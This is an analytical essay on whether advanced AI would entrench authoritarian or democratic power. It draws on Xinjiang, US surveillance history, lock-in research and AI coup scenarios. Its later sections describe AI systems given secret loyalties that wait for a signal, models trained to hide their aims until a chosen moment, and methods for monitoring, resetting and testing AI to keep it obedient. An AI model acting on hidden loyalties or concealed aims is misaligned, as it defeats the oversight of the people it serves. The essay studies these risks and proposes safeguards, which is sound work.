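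Next, the central system sends an "investigative mission" to an official's phone. The official visits the person, asks a set list of questions, and reports whether they seem suspicious. The app also scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, and an official who seems disloyal risks detention too.

Police and other administrators then decide what to do with the person. The Chinese constitution requires a prosecutor or court to approve arrests, but Human Rights Watch found no sign that either did so. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers one week in June 2017 in southern Xinjiang. IJOP flagged 24,412 people that week. Officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two-thirds, to "education and training", the official name for the camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. ICIJ, a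 network of investigative journalists, published the bulletin as part of the leaked "China Cables" after experts judged the documents authentic.

A leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture gives the reasons for more than 2,000 detentions. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) reports that officials cited terrorism or extremism in only about 10% of cases, and did not accuse even those people of violence. About four in five of them were on the list because of someone else, usually a relative. The reason given for one woman's detention was four phone calls from a foreign number, which her sister answered when Human Rights Watch called it.

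Anthropic cites Xinjiang as an example of repression on a scale that humans alone could not achieve. That is probably true, but the system also needed many humans. Authorities there sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch people in their homes. One official told Human Rights Watch that quotas had led his colleagues to arrest people more or less at random, including drunkards and people who were "lazy". Later, officials grew tired or uneasy and asked leading questions so they could clear people quickly. With fewer humans involved, the repression might not have eased even that much.

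In December 2019 Xinjiang's government announced that everyone in the camps had "graduated". Many camps did close, but others became prisons, and prosecutors there have charged more than half a million people since 2017. Foreign publicity and sanctions may have helped close the camps, but no Chinese court or newspaper did. Sania and colleagues report that IJOP is still expanding.

### Does surveillance AI prevent unrest?

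Xinjiang is an extreme case. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied the effects of the same technology in the rest of China. They matched 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts, and found that local police bought significantly more facial recognition in the three months after unrest in their area.

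It is harder to show that the cameras worked, because places that expect unrest buy more of them. Beraja and his colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which the police can't control. In areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition, good protest weather led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. This suggests that the technology deters protest, though other differences between the areas might explain the result. The data on unrest also come from news reports, so the effect would look larger than it was if areas with more cameras were also better at keeping protests out of the news.

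The government's purchases also helped the companies. Firms that won facial recognition contracts produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for commercial customers. An autocracy's demand for control can therefore speed up its AI industry, although the study concerns facial recognition, not the large models that now lead the field.

A second paper by the same four economists, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, counted 201 Chinese deals to export facial recognition and 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy the technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. To check whether these countries simply bought more of everything from China, the paper also examined Chinese exports of other advanced technologies. It found no similar bias there or in American exports of AI.

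This supports Anthropic's claim that Chinese surveillance technology helps other autocrats, but does not prove it. Political institutions tended to get worse in countries around the time they imported the technology, but a government that was already becoming more repressive would be eager to buy it. Democracies have supplied autocrats as well. Thermo Fisher, an American company, sold DNA sequencers to the police in Xinjiang and stopped only in 2019, after Human Rights Watch and others publicised the sales.

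### The same steps in American immigration enforcement

The United States is the most relevant democracy to compare with China, and the best current U.S. example is Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. ICE is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which uses AI most often for law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

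ICE also starts by combining data that others collected for other purposes. Its agents use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to compare strangers' faces or fingerprints with government records. According to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), agents have used it on American protesters as well as suspected illegal immigrants. Elite, a tool built by the company Palantir, uses records from the federal health department. Cushing (2026), on the website Techdirt, relays a 404 Media investigation into Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity. In November 2026, Immigration Analytics' *ICE License Plate Readers* (2026) described a report that ICE officers were scanning number plates at random despite the department's own privacy limits.

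Elite then helps agents choose targets. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* describes a map of people ICE might deport, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be correct. Agents can use the map to pick neighbourhoods to raid. The Border Patrol units pass names to local police, who stop drivers without suspecting them of any specific crime. *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* (2026), from the campaign site Ban the Cams, points out that Mobile Fortify produces possible matches but cannot confirm who someone is.

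Surveillance leads to arrests, sometimes on a large scale. In early 2026, DHS sent thousands of agents to Minnesota. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, cite the city of Minneapolis's estimate of 4,000 arrests and argue that Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app, was integral to the operation. Some people stayed home for weeks out of fear.

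Up to this point the American process resembles the Chinese one in several ways, but what people could do about it afterwards was very different. In Oregon, immigrants challenged arrests that ICE had made without warrants. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that agents had to describe Elite under oath and that the judge issued a preliminary injunction. In May 2026 another federal judge ordered DHS and the Justice Department to stop pressing Facebook and Apple to ban groups and apps that track ICE, according to the Chicago Sun-Times (2026). DHS also has to publish a list of its AI systems, the *AI Use Case Inventory*, which includes Mobile Fortify and rates it "high-impact". Nobody in Xinjiang could cross-examine the police about IJOP, and Human Rights Watch had to reverse-engineer a copy of the app to learn what it did.

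The share of people detained also differs. At its height, the campaign in Xinjiang may have put one in 13 of the region's Turkic Muslims in camps, most of them for things that were legal. In early 2026 ICE was holding around 70,000 people at a time, about one in 200 of the immigrants living in the United States without permission. Many of them had broken immigration law, although agents have also wrongly held American citizens.

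The lawsuits have not stopped the surveillance from growing. According to Ban the Cams, DHS weakened its privacy reviews and removed department-wide limits on facial recognition, which allowed it to approve the Mobile Fortify app quickly. Cox (2026) revealed in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE intended to give a similar app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. FedScoop, which covers government technology, found that DHS had withdrawn the "high-impact" label from one border system without giving a reason.

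There are also signs of retaliation against people who watch immigration agents at work. Three observers sued DHS in July 2026. *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (Raw Story, 2026) reports their claim that the department illegally recorded them and then cancelled their trusted-traveller status, which speeds people through airports and borders. Court records from Maine suggest this would be technically easy, because ICE's data on a person can feed into border screening (Kimery, 2026, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*). Losing that status is a much milder punishment than being sent to a camp, but if the claim is true, the government still punished people for lawfully observing it.

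Court orders help only if officials obey them. Cushing writes that the Trump administration has in some cases continued practices after losing in court. If that became normal, the biggest difference between the two systems would shrink.

### What exposure changed, and how long it took

From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran a secret programme, COINTELPRO, to disrupt political groups in the United States. It first targeted the Communist Party, and later civil rights organisations, the Ku Klux Klan and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, got people sacked and stirred up violence between rival groups. In 1964 they posted Martin Luther King a tape made from bugs in his hotel rooms, with a letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself.

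Activists, rather than an official watchdog, exposed the FBI's COINTELPRO programme. In March 1971 they burgled an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent the files to newspapers, and the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, shut the programme down a few weeks later. A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. It found that the FBI had approved more than 2,000 COINTELPRO actions, that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained copies of millions of telegrams.

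In response, the attorney general restricted investigations of political groups, Congress set up permanent intelligence committees, and a 1978 law required warrants from a special court for intelligence wiretaps inside the country. But hardly anyone went to prison or lost a career over the abuses. A jury convicted two senior FBI officials over illegal break-ins, and President Reagan pardoned both. Later attorneys general loosened the restrictions, and in the 1980s the FBI spent years investigating Americans who opposed Reagan's policy in El Salvador.

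After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, which showed who had called whom, when, and for how long. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told the Senate that the agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents proving that it did. A federal oversight board found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In 2015 an appeals court ruled the bulk collection illegal, and Congress ended it a month later.

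Surveillance of foreigners continued through PRISM, a program also described in the Snowden documents, in which the NSA obtains emails and other messages from American internet companies. The law behind it, Section 702, allows the agency to target non-Americans abroad without individual warrants. Congress renewed it in 2018 and 2024. The NSA also collects the messages Americans send to those targets. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that FBI staff had improperly searched this data for racial justice protesters and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. After the FBI tightened its rules, its searches for Americans fell from nearly three million in 2021 to under 60,000 in 2023.

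### Similar tools, different regimes?

One could read all this as evidence that regime type matters less than people think. Both kinds of government combine data from unrelated sources, watch protesters and trust unreliable software. In the United States, official safeguards did not catch the worst abuses. A burglary in 1971 and a leak in 2013 exposed them, and Snowden still faces criminal charges for the leak.

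But we know so much about American abuses partly because the United States is a democracy. Reporters could publish the stolen files, senators could demand more, and judges could rule against the government. Human Rights Watch, a fierce critic of both governments, accepts that surveillance can erode democracies too, but says privacy laws, independent courts, free media and civil society help to expose and check it. The leaks from Xinjiang were just as revealing as Snowden's, but they led to no trial, inquiry or change in the law inside China. For a country's own citizens, then, the two kinds of regime differ greatly, even where they use much the same software.

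Democracy's advantage is smaller for people who are not citizens. Congress stopped the bulk collection of Americans' phone records but kept the programme aimed at foreigners. Lavender, the deadliest of the six systems, selected targets among Palestinians in Gaza, who have no vote in Israel. Non-citizens have won some protection from American courts, as in Oregon, but they were in the United States and could sue. If the United States won the AI race, most people under its power would be abroad and could not count on that protection.

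Correction was also slow. COINTELPRO lasted 15 years and the bulk collection of phone records about 14. Those delays were bad for the victims, but the government's power over the country changed little during them, so reform was still possible when the programs were exposed. If AI developed as fast as Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect, courts and voters might no longer be able to correct a government that had abused it for 14 years.

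## Could an authoritarian regime with advanced AI last indefinitely?

No totalitarian regime has yet lasted a century. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years. The Communist Party ruled Russia and then the Soviet Union for 74 years, but relied on mass terror for only part of that time. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for 78 years, since 1948. If advanced AI removed whatever brought down or softened such regimes, an authoritarian regime that controlled it could do harm for far longer than any dictatorship in history.

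### What has ended totalitarian regimes

*Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), by Stephen Clare for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists three ways a totalitarian regime can end. Outside powers can defeat it, people inside it can resist, or new leaders can soften or wreck the system they inherit.

Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy and imperial Japan. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and could have ruled for life if he had started fewer wars. This is slightly too strong, since German officers nearly killed Hitler with a bomb in July 1944, but by then Germany was losing the war.

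Popular anger alone has often not been enough to bring down a dictator. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of their subjects starved. Uprisings tend to succeed when soldiers and police refuse to suppress them. In October 1989 some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, and the security forces let them pass. Two months later the Romanian army changed sides, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was dead within days. In August 1991 a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow. Refusal does not always work. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his soldiers against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The party imprisoned him, and his army took part in the crackdown under another commander.

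Caplan considers succession the most important factor. Khrushchev, who won the struggle to replace Stalin, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping did something similar after Mao. Gorbachev's modest reforms ran out of control and ended the Soviet Union. In each case the old system could probably have continued, and conditions were better when the reforms began than during the worst terror. The new leaders reformed because they weren't willing to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to preserve the old system.

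Caplan argues that reformers kept emerging among committed communists because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea has, but then it learns little from others and falls behind them economically and militarily. So it has to choose between exposing its future leaders to foreign ideas and becoming too weak to defend itself. This dilemma disappears if no free countries are left to compare with or fall behind. Caplan therefore fears a totalitarian world government most, followed by a world divided among a few totalitarian states.

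North Korea doesn't fit this theory well. It has passed power from father to son twice without softening much, and no one has overthrown it despite its poverty, partly because it has nuclear weapons and China's protection. Caplan also says that ordinary authoritarian governments are much more durable than totalitarian ones. Many of them make their citizens reasonably prosperous, so contact with the outside world does little damage to morale. Today's CCP is closer to this description than Mao's was, so it might need less help from AI to survive for a very long time, though the surviving regime would also be less terrible than Maoism.

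### Replacing soldiers, police and informers

Every dictator so far has needed other people to carry out orders. In Bueno de Mesquita's theory of political survival, this is the main limit on a ruler, who stays in office only by keeping enough generals and officials content. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, applies the theory to AI. If AI systems that reliably obey the dictator can run the army, the police and the civil service, he no longer depends on human supporters who could abandon him.

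Firing on the protesters in Leipzig in 1989 would have required someone to give the order, officers to pass it on, and several thousand men to obey it while looking at their neighbours. A drone force would need only the order, and automated police don't get tired or uneasy the way some officials in Xinjiang did.

Informers would be easier still to replace, because so much of what people say and do already passes through computers. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a study of how AI could make institutions last, estimated the cost of having an AI as capable as a person watch someone constantly. At 2022 prices, chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. Using a separate AI to watch each of China's 1.4 billion people day and night would have cost about $120 trillion a year, roughly the output of the whole world economy. But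 the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 every decade. After ten years, the annual cost would be around $20 trillion at the slow rate, about the size of China's economy, or around $400 billion at the fast rate, about 2% of it. A real system would be cheaper, since simple software could do most of the watching and call on a better model only when something looked odd.

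Caplan thinks surveillance of the public matters less than it seems. Totalitarian governments were already very stable without it, and the later Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The danger to these regimes came from secret doubters inside the party. A reliable lie detector might have exposed Gorbachev, whereas cameras in every street would not have. A system that made party officials unnecessary could also remove this danger, because their private opinions would matter little once they had no power.

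An automated army does create a new weakness. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that someone might seize such an army by hacking it or by hiding secret instructions in its software. A dictator can judge whether a general seems nervous, but he can't personally inspect the code of a million drones, so he would depend on the engineers who built them and on whatever AI he used to check the engineers' work. He would rely on far fewer people than Stalin did, but a few disloyal engineers could do more damage than the same number of disloyal policemen. Rulers who understood this might keep some human soldiers as insurance.

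### Storing a regime's values

Loyal machines would protect a dictator from coups and uprisings, but he would still die, and his successor might be a reformer like Deng Xiaoping. Medicine could postpone his death. Caplan believes that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if they had stayed in perfect health. But Finnveden and colleagues report an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, because most lose power in other ways first. That average includes many weak rulers, though, and advanced AI would protect a dictator from most of the other ways of losing power.

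Finnveden and colleagues describe a more thorough solution, in which AI keeps pursuing the regime's goals even after the ruler dies. They assume the AI can do everything a person can do, at least as well and as cheaply, but it doesn't have to be superintelligent.

The regime first needs a record of what it wants. Constitutions and scriptures are poor records because they don't cover new situations, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about genetic engineering. An AI that had spent years questioning a ruler about difficult cases could answer for him after his death. If scientists learned to copy a human brain into a computer, the ruler could leave behind a copy of his mind.

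Computers can store such a record almost perfectly. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year. With three copies, a computer can compare them every year and restore the version that most of them share. The chance that two or more are corrupted in the same year is about 0.03%. With 11 copies, the chance that most are corrupted is less than one in two billion. Better methods achieve the same reliability with less storage. These figures assume that errors occur independently. A fire could destroy every copy kept in one building, so the regime would keep them on different continents.

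### Making AI carry them out

A perfect record of a dictator's wishes is useless if the AI systems in charge of the army don't follow it. Making sure they do depends on alignment, which nobody has solved. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a regime with no serious rivals would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do now. It could stop at human-level systems, which are easier to check than superhuman ones, and it could use slow and expensive tests because no competitor would overtake it in the meantime. Its AI would also not need to match the ruler's values exactly, since a dictator might prefer an AI that got a few details wrong to human successors who could change everything.

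The legal philosopher Scott Veitch argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that advanced AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. He says AI is becoming "a-legal", meaning that the categories of legal and illegal do not apply to it. Authoritarian states govern through fear and loyalty, but an AI agent cannot go to prison, does not fear pain and can copy itself abroad, so threats have no effect on it. It can imitate devotion to the party but cannot feel it. Veitch adds that an autocracy that justifies itself by delivering growth would anger millions of its citizens by putting them out of work.

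AI developers shape a system's behaviour in training, test it, and replace it if it misbehaves. None of this relies on fear, which Veitch is right to say can't make software obey. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a snapshot of a model that had proved completely obedient and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Such a model could carry out arrests whether or not it felt any loyalty. Unemployed citizens would also be much less of a threat to a government whose police were machines.

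If Veitch is right that nobody can align such systems, dictators will not be able to use them to rule for ever. But Finnveden and colleagues expect that AI systems will probably end up in control if people keep building more capable AI without solving alignment. Veitch also thinks that democracies are equally unable to restrain the technology. His argument is therefore a reason to worry more about whether anyone will control advanced AI than about who will.

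### Keeping the AI from changing its mind

Error correction protects stored data, but an AI at work also has to learn. Human values seem to be mixed up with everything else people know, which is why experience can change them. The same may be true of AI. An AI that ran a dictator's prisons for fifty years might gradually change its judgment about who belonged in them, even if its hardware never failed.

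Finnveden and colleagues propose several defences, which the regime could use together:

- **Resetting.** An AI that does a routine job goes back to its original, well-tested state every day or every week, so it never has long enough to drift.
- **Consulting the original.** When something new and important comes up, the regime starts fresh copies of the original AI and asks them to decide. It can brief each copy differently and have them argue, to check that the answer does not depend on the order in which they heard the facts.
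- **Supervision.** Some jobs need years of accumulated knowledge. Copies that have learned less watch the AI systems doing these jobs and stop anything dangerous.
- **Testing.** The regime puts its AI through simulated crises, including chances to betray it, and examines the system's internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

These methods work well against random changes. If one copy in ten drifts, the other nine can outvote it. The methods work less well if some argument or discovery changes the mind of every copy that understands it. Suppose any sufficiently intelligent system that studies ethics comes to believe that its prisoners deserve freedom. Then every copy that studies ethics will vote the same way, and a supervisor who examines their reasoning may agree with them.

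The regime could still forbid the study of ethics, or train simple systems to recognise the dangerous argument and keep other systems away from it. If that was not enough, it could stop philosophical and technological progress altogether. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their case is weaker here, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that a regime could eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

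This last resort brings back Caplan's dilemma, because a regime can safely forbid its AI to learn only if nobody else's AI is learning. If the CCP controlled only China while America kept advancing, freezing its technology would leave it as exposed as any other hermit kingdom. So the most reliable way to keep values fixed requires something close to world domination, or an agreement among all the major powers to stagnate.

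### Surviving disasters and enemies

Natural disasters would be the lesser problem. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or permanently wrecking civilisation this century. If the risk stayed the same, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a million years, so a regime would need to be much more resilient than humanity is now to expect to last that long. A regime with advanced AI probably could be, because AI does not catch diseases and, with nuclear power, could survive several years without sunlight after an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption, which would starve most people.

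Human enemies are a bigger problem. Finnveden and colleagues assume a "dominant institution" that already has unchallenged military and economic power and can produce as many loyal AI systems as it likes. It would need to stop other people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it did not control. It could do this by watching everyone, though much less might be enough. Their main doubt is about computer security, since a single hack could do more damage in a very centralised world than in a divided one. They also make an exception for aliens, whom we are unlikely to meet for billions of years.

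Whether such a regime could last indefinitely depends largely on the assumption that it dominates its rivals. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Karnofsky considers which causes of change technology could eliminate, including death, the replacement of one generation by another, and natural events. He thinks competition between societies is the most likely to survive, because a government with perfect control over its own people can still lose a war. But he gives three reasons why it might not. The first developer of AI that automates research might gain a lead equivalent to several centuries of progress in a few months. The great powers might agree to divide up space and leave each other alone. Or territory in space might be so easy to defend that nobody tries to attack it.

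Caplan had already answered an earlier version of the first point in his 2008 chapter. Bostrom had suggested in 2006 that a breakthrough in a field such as AI could let one country subdue the rest. Caplan thought modern communications would spread the discovery before that country could use it to dominate the others. This was a reasonable guess about a scientific idea, but less convincing about a technology that also needs enormous numbers of specialised chips.

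Some countries would join forces against a would-be world dictator, but others might cooperate with one, as Nazi Germany, Italy and Japan did with each other and as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea do today. Foreign resistance would also do little for people inside a nuclear-armed autocracy that didn't try to expand. Such a regime might last for a very long time, though it would control only part of humanity's future.

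### From feasible to likely

Finnveden and colleagues think that if most of the world's economic and military power backed an institution of this kind, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They present this as a claim about feasibility and do not claim that anyone will build such an institution. Perhaps hardly any ruler would create a system he could not later change.

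There are some reasons to expect that somebody might make a regime permanent. Many past rulers wanted their influence to last. A regime could also begin by making itself secure for just a few decades and improve the system later. Karnofsky points out that a society has to keep avoiding lock-in, but if it ever chooses lock-in, it may need only a few years to make that choice permanent. If the chance of lock-in were just 0.1% each year, it would be 63% over a thousand years. But this reasoning applies to every kind of permanent arrangement, including good ones, so it gives no reason to expect a tyranny in particular.

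Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last for at least 1,000 years. His estimate depends heavily on the number of countries. If that number does not fall over the next 1,000 years, he lowers the risk to 0.1%, and if it falls to one, he raises the risk to 25%. Genetic testing for personality affects his estimate less. Assuming such tests become cheap and accurate, he puts the risk at 3% if parents can use them freely and 10% if governments regulate them extensively.

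Clare estimated the risk over roughly the next century by multiplying three numbers:

- a 25% chance that AI and other technologies make it technically possible for a ruler to entrench himself;
- a 25% chance that a leader or group tries to do so;
- a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

The result is about 0.3%, which Clare gives as 1 in 330 (1 in 320 without rounding). The figure for success is low because success would require defeating rivals, overcoming resistance and anticipating everything that might go wrong later.

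Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the answer, but the first two can increase only fourfold before they reach 100%, while the chance of success can increase twentyfold.

| Assumption | Technology makes it possible | Someone tries | They succeed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clare's estimate | 25% | 25% | 5% | 0.3% (1 in 320) |
| The technology certainly arrives | 100% | 25% | 5% | 1.25% (1 in 80) |
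| Someone certainly tries | 25% | 100% | 5% | 1.25% (1 in 80) |
| An attempt has an even chance | 25% | 25% | 50% | 3.1% (1 in 32) |
| An attempt certainly succeeds | 25% | 25% | 100% | 6.25% (1 in 16) |

Clare is very unsure of all three numbers, and the result also depends heavily on what counts as success. An earlier version of the article, which 80,000 Hours has since revised in response to feedback, put the chance of a totalitarian regime lasting forever at about 1 in 30,000, a hundredth of the current figure. Another 80,000 Hours article, *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at "much less than 1%".

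Caplan's estimate of 5% over 1,000 years is similar to Clare's 0.3% over 100 years. If the risk were the same in every century, Caplan's estimate would be about 0.5% per century. The similarity may be a coincidence, because Caplan was thinking mainly of countries gradually merging into a world government, while Clare was thinking mainly of AI.

Both numbers estimate the chance that a lasting tyranny will arise at all, but the comparative premise is about what would follow if an authoritarian state won. If such a state already had the technology and dominated the world, we could keep Clare's 25% for the chance that its leaders try to make their rule permanent and give them an even chance of succeeding. The risk would then be 12.5%, or 40 times Clare's overall estimate. The even chance is only an illustration, but most of the obstacles that made Clare's estimate so low would already be gone.

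Caplan's 25% for a world with one country is a conditional estimate of this kind. He expected any world government to begin democratically, so his figure is mostly the chance that an elected world government later turns totalitarian. If he is right, the risk would presumably be higher in a world conquered by an autocracy, but it would still be substantial under a democratic world government.

### Would a secure ruler relax?

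A regime could last indefinitely and still become less brutal over time. Governments censor newspapers and imprison critics largely because they are afraid of losing power, so a ruler whose army could not rebel would have much less reason to do either. Finnveden and colleagues expect that a dominant institution would have little or no need to control what people said, as long as its AI stayed loyal whatever it heard.

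A dictator could also easily afford to be kind to his subjects. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger, he could give everyone twice today's average income with 2% of what it produced. He would only have to care about them a little, or enjoy being popular, to do so.

The main reply is that the worst regimes did not kill mainly to stay in power. Caplan thinks only a small part of totalitarian brutality was necessary for that, and the rest was an attempt to remake human nature or to get rid of people who could not be remade. Hitler murdered the Jews even though they were not about to overthrow him. Stalin had already defeated his main rivals when he began the Great Terror of 1937 and 1938, though he may well have believed he was surrounded by traitors. His police shot around 700,000 people in those two years. Making a ruler more secure does not help his victims if he is a fanatic, and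 may not help them if he is paranoid.

Technology might allow even a fanatic to use less violence. Caplan imagines drugs or genetic engineering that would make people docile, so that they wanted what the government wanted. The government would then not need camps. It is hard to say whether this would be better than the old kind of totalitarianism, since people would be content but would have lost the ability to object.

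Security also removes some of the reasons that selfish rulers now have for treating people well. Today they need healthy workers, educated engineers and willing soldiers, and if they treat people too badly, the talented and the rich may leave. If machines did all this work and there were no foreign country to flee to, neither reason would apply, and how a ruler treated people would depend almost entirely on his character. So I expect outcomes to vary more under secure autocrats than under past ones, with some much milder than today's China and some worse than anything in history.

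### Locking in a liberal constitution

The same method could preserve values other than a dictator's. Finnveden and colleagues include ensuring that future decisions are democratic among the goals that AI could preserve. Loyal AI police could refuse to obey a president who cancelled an election, just as they could refuse to join a revolt against a dictator. An institution could also allow change only through a few approved means, such as voting, so that nobody could seize power but the public could still replace the government and its laws. Karnofsky, who finds lock-in frightening in general, accepts that permanent protection for human rights could be good.

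Lock-in therefore makes the choice between regimes matter more, but it doesn't show which is better. If life were better under the autocracy, a million years of that life would count just as heavily in the autocracy's favour.

The possibility of lock-in would be a more direct reason to prefer democratic control if autocracies were more likely than democracies to lock in their systems. There is some reason to think they are, because a single ruler can decide to make his wishes permanent, while a democracy would have to persuade many people who disagree about what to preserve. But a democracy that never locks in its own system remains open to capture by someone who would make their own rule permanent.

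Democracies have tried mild forms of lock-in, with mixed results. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. The American constitution of 1787 forbade any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves.

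## Would democratic control survive advanced AI?

A democracy could win the race to advanced AI and then be taken over by its own president, a general or the head of an AI company, but the comparative premise assumes that it would stay democratic. If the state behaved as badly after a takeover as an authoritarian winner would, a 50% chance of takeover would halve the expected advantage of democratic control.

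### How AI could make coups easier

Soldiers or other elites seized power by force or the threat of it more than 200 times between 1950 and 2010, but hardly ever in long-established democracies. A general who wants to overthrow an elected government has to persuade other officers to join in, but most of them are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, that AI could remove this obstacle if it outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and can run robots in place of soldiers.

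One danger is that leaders openly make AI systems loyal to themselves. Forethought imagines an army that hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and their developers train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders, even though nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them. A better rule is hard to write because the president, legislature and courts may disagree about what the law requires in a constitutional crisis.

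South Korea shows how human soldiers can help a democracy survive. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but lawmakers got inside and voted the decree down within hours. When the constitutional court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Robots designed to obey the president even when his orders broke the law would have kept the lawmakers out.

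AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could replace most of the staff with obedient AI, then tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would build the generation after that and pass the loyalty on. Years later, the company could sell the army control software that passes every test and waits for his signal. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until a chosen moment. In 2025 Forethought thought it would be very hard to do this to a prominent model unnoticed because of the technical work required, but AI could eventually do that work. This is the most speculative of the three dangers, since methods for detecting hidden loyalties will improve too.

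Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Very few organisations can afford to build it, and the leader's advantage could grow quickly once AI does most AI research. Companies also have good safety reasons to keep their best hacking and weapons-design systems from the public and most of their own employees, but chief executives and senior officials could demand exemptions. With a large enough lead in hacking, a small group could take over the army's robots. It could also use automated factories to build its own drones, with no workers who might warn the government. The group would not need to control the whole army, because some past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

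The argument relies on imagined scenarios, because nobody has yet attempted a coup of this kind. But a plotter would need only one of these advantages, and each makes the others easier to get. For example, an executive with exclusive access to the best AI could hide loyalties in it that no outside auditor had the skill to find.

### How an elected leader could become a permanent ruler

Elected leaders may be more of a threat to democracy than generals and company bosses. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, classified how countries lost their "free" status in the ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties. Since 1972, leaders already in office had caused 76% of these losses and coups 23%. Treisman attributes the leaders' high share to coups becoming much rarer, rather than to leaders becoming unusually destructive.

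Forethought describes a scenario in which an elected leader uses AI to strengthen his hold on power. He moves the most advanced AI development into a new government agency, citing national security, and keeps the best systems for himself and a few aides. They use these systems to plan election campaigns and find gaps in the law. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully, so cheap AI also lets him investigate every opponent's taxes and permits while leaving his allies alone. He replaces civil servants with AI that follows his instructions, perhaps even at the commission that runs elections.

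The leader's own AI then shuts down the power grid in a cyberattack, but he blames a foreign enemy, declares an emergency and eventually dissolves the legislature. Strikes do little harm because machines do most of the work. He no longer needs the allies who helped him, so he can replace them with AI as well. He can also use the lock-in methods described earlier to keep his policies in place after his death.

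The scenario has weak points. In Forethought's version, superhuman campaigning wins the leader landslide victories, but the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found in 2018 that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of about zero on how Americans voted in general elections. AI may be more persuasive than traditional campaigning, but perhaps not by enough to produce landslides. The scenario also requires the leader to have much better AI than anyone else. If several companies had systems of similar quality, opposition parties, journalists and judges could use them to expose his actions. The early steps are more worrying because most of them are legal, and a frightened public might support them.

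### Which safeguards could a democracy adopt?

Forethought thinks countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early enough. Its main proposals suit democracies and autocracies to different degrees.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Which regime is better placed to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses illegal orders, including the head of state's | A leader using loyal machines against the constitution | Democracy, since a dictator has no wish for AI that can refuse him |
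| Military command shared so that nobody controls enough AI for a coup | A coup by one commander or by the head of state | Democracy; dictators divide their generals but keep the final say |
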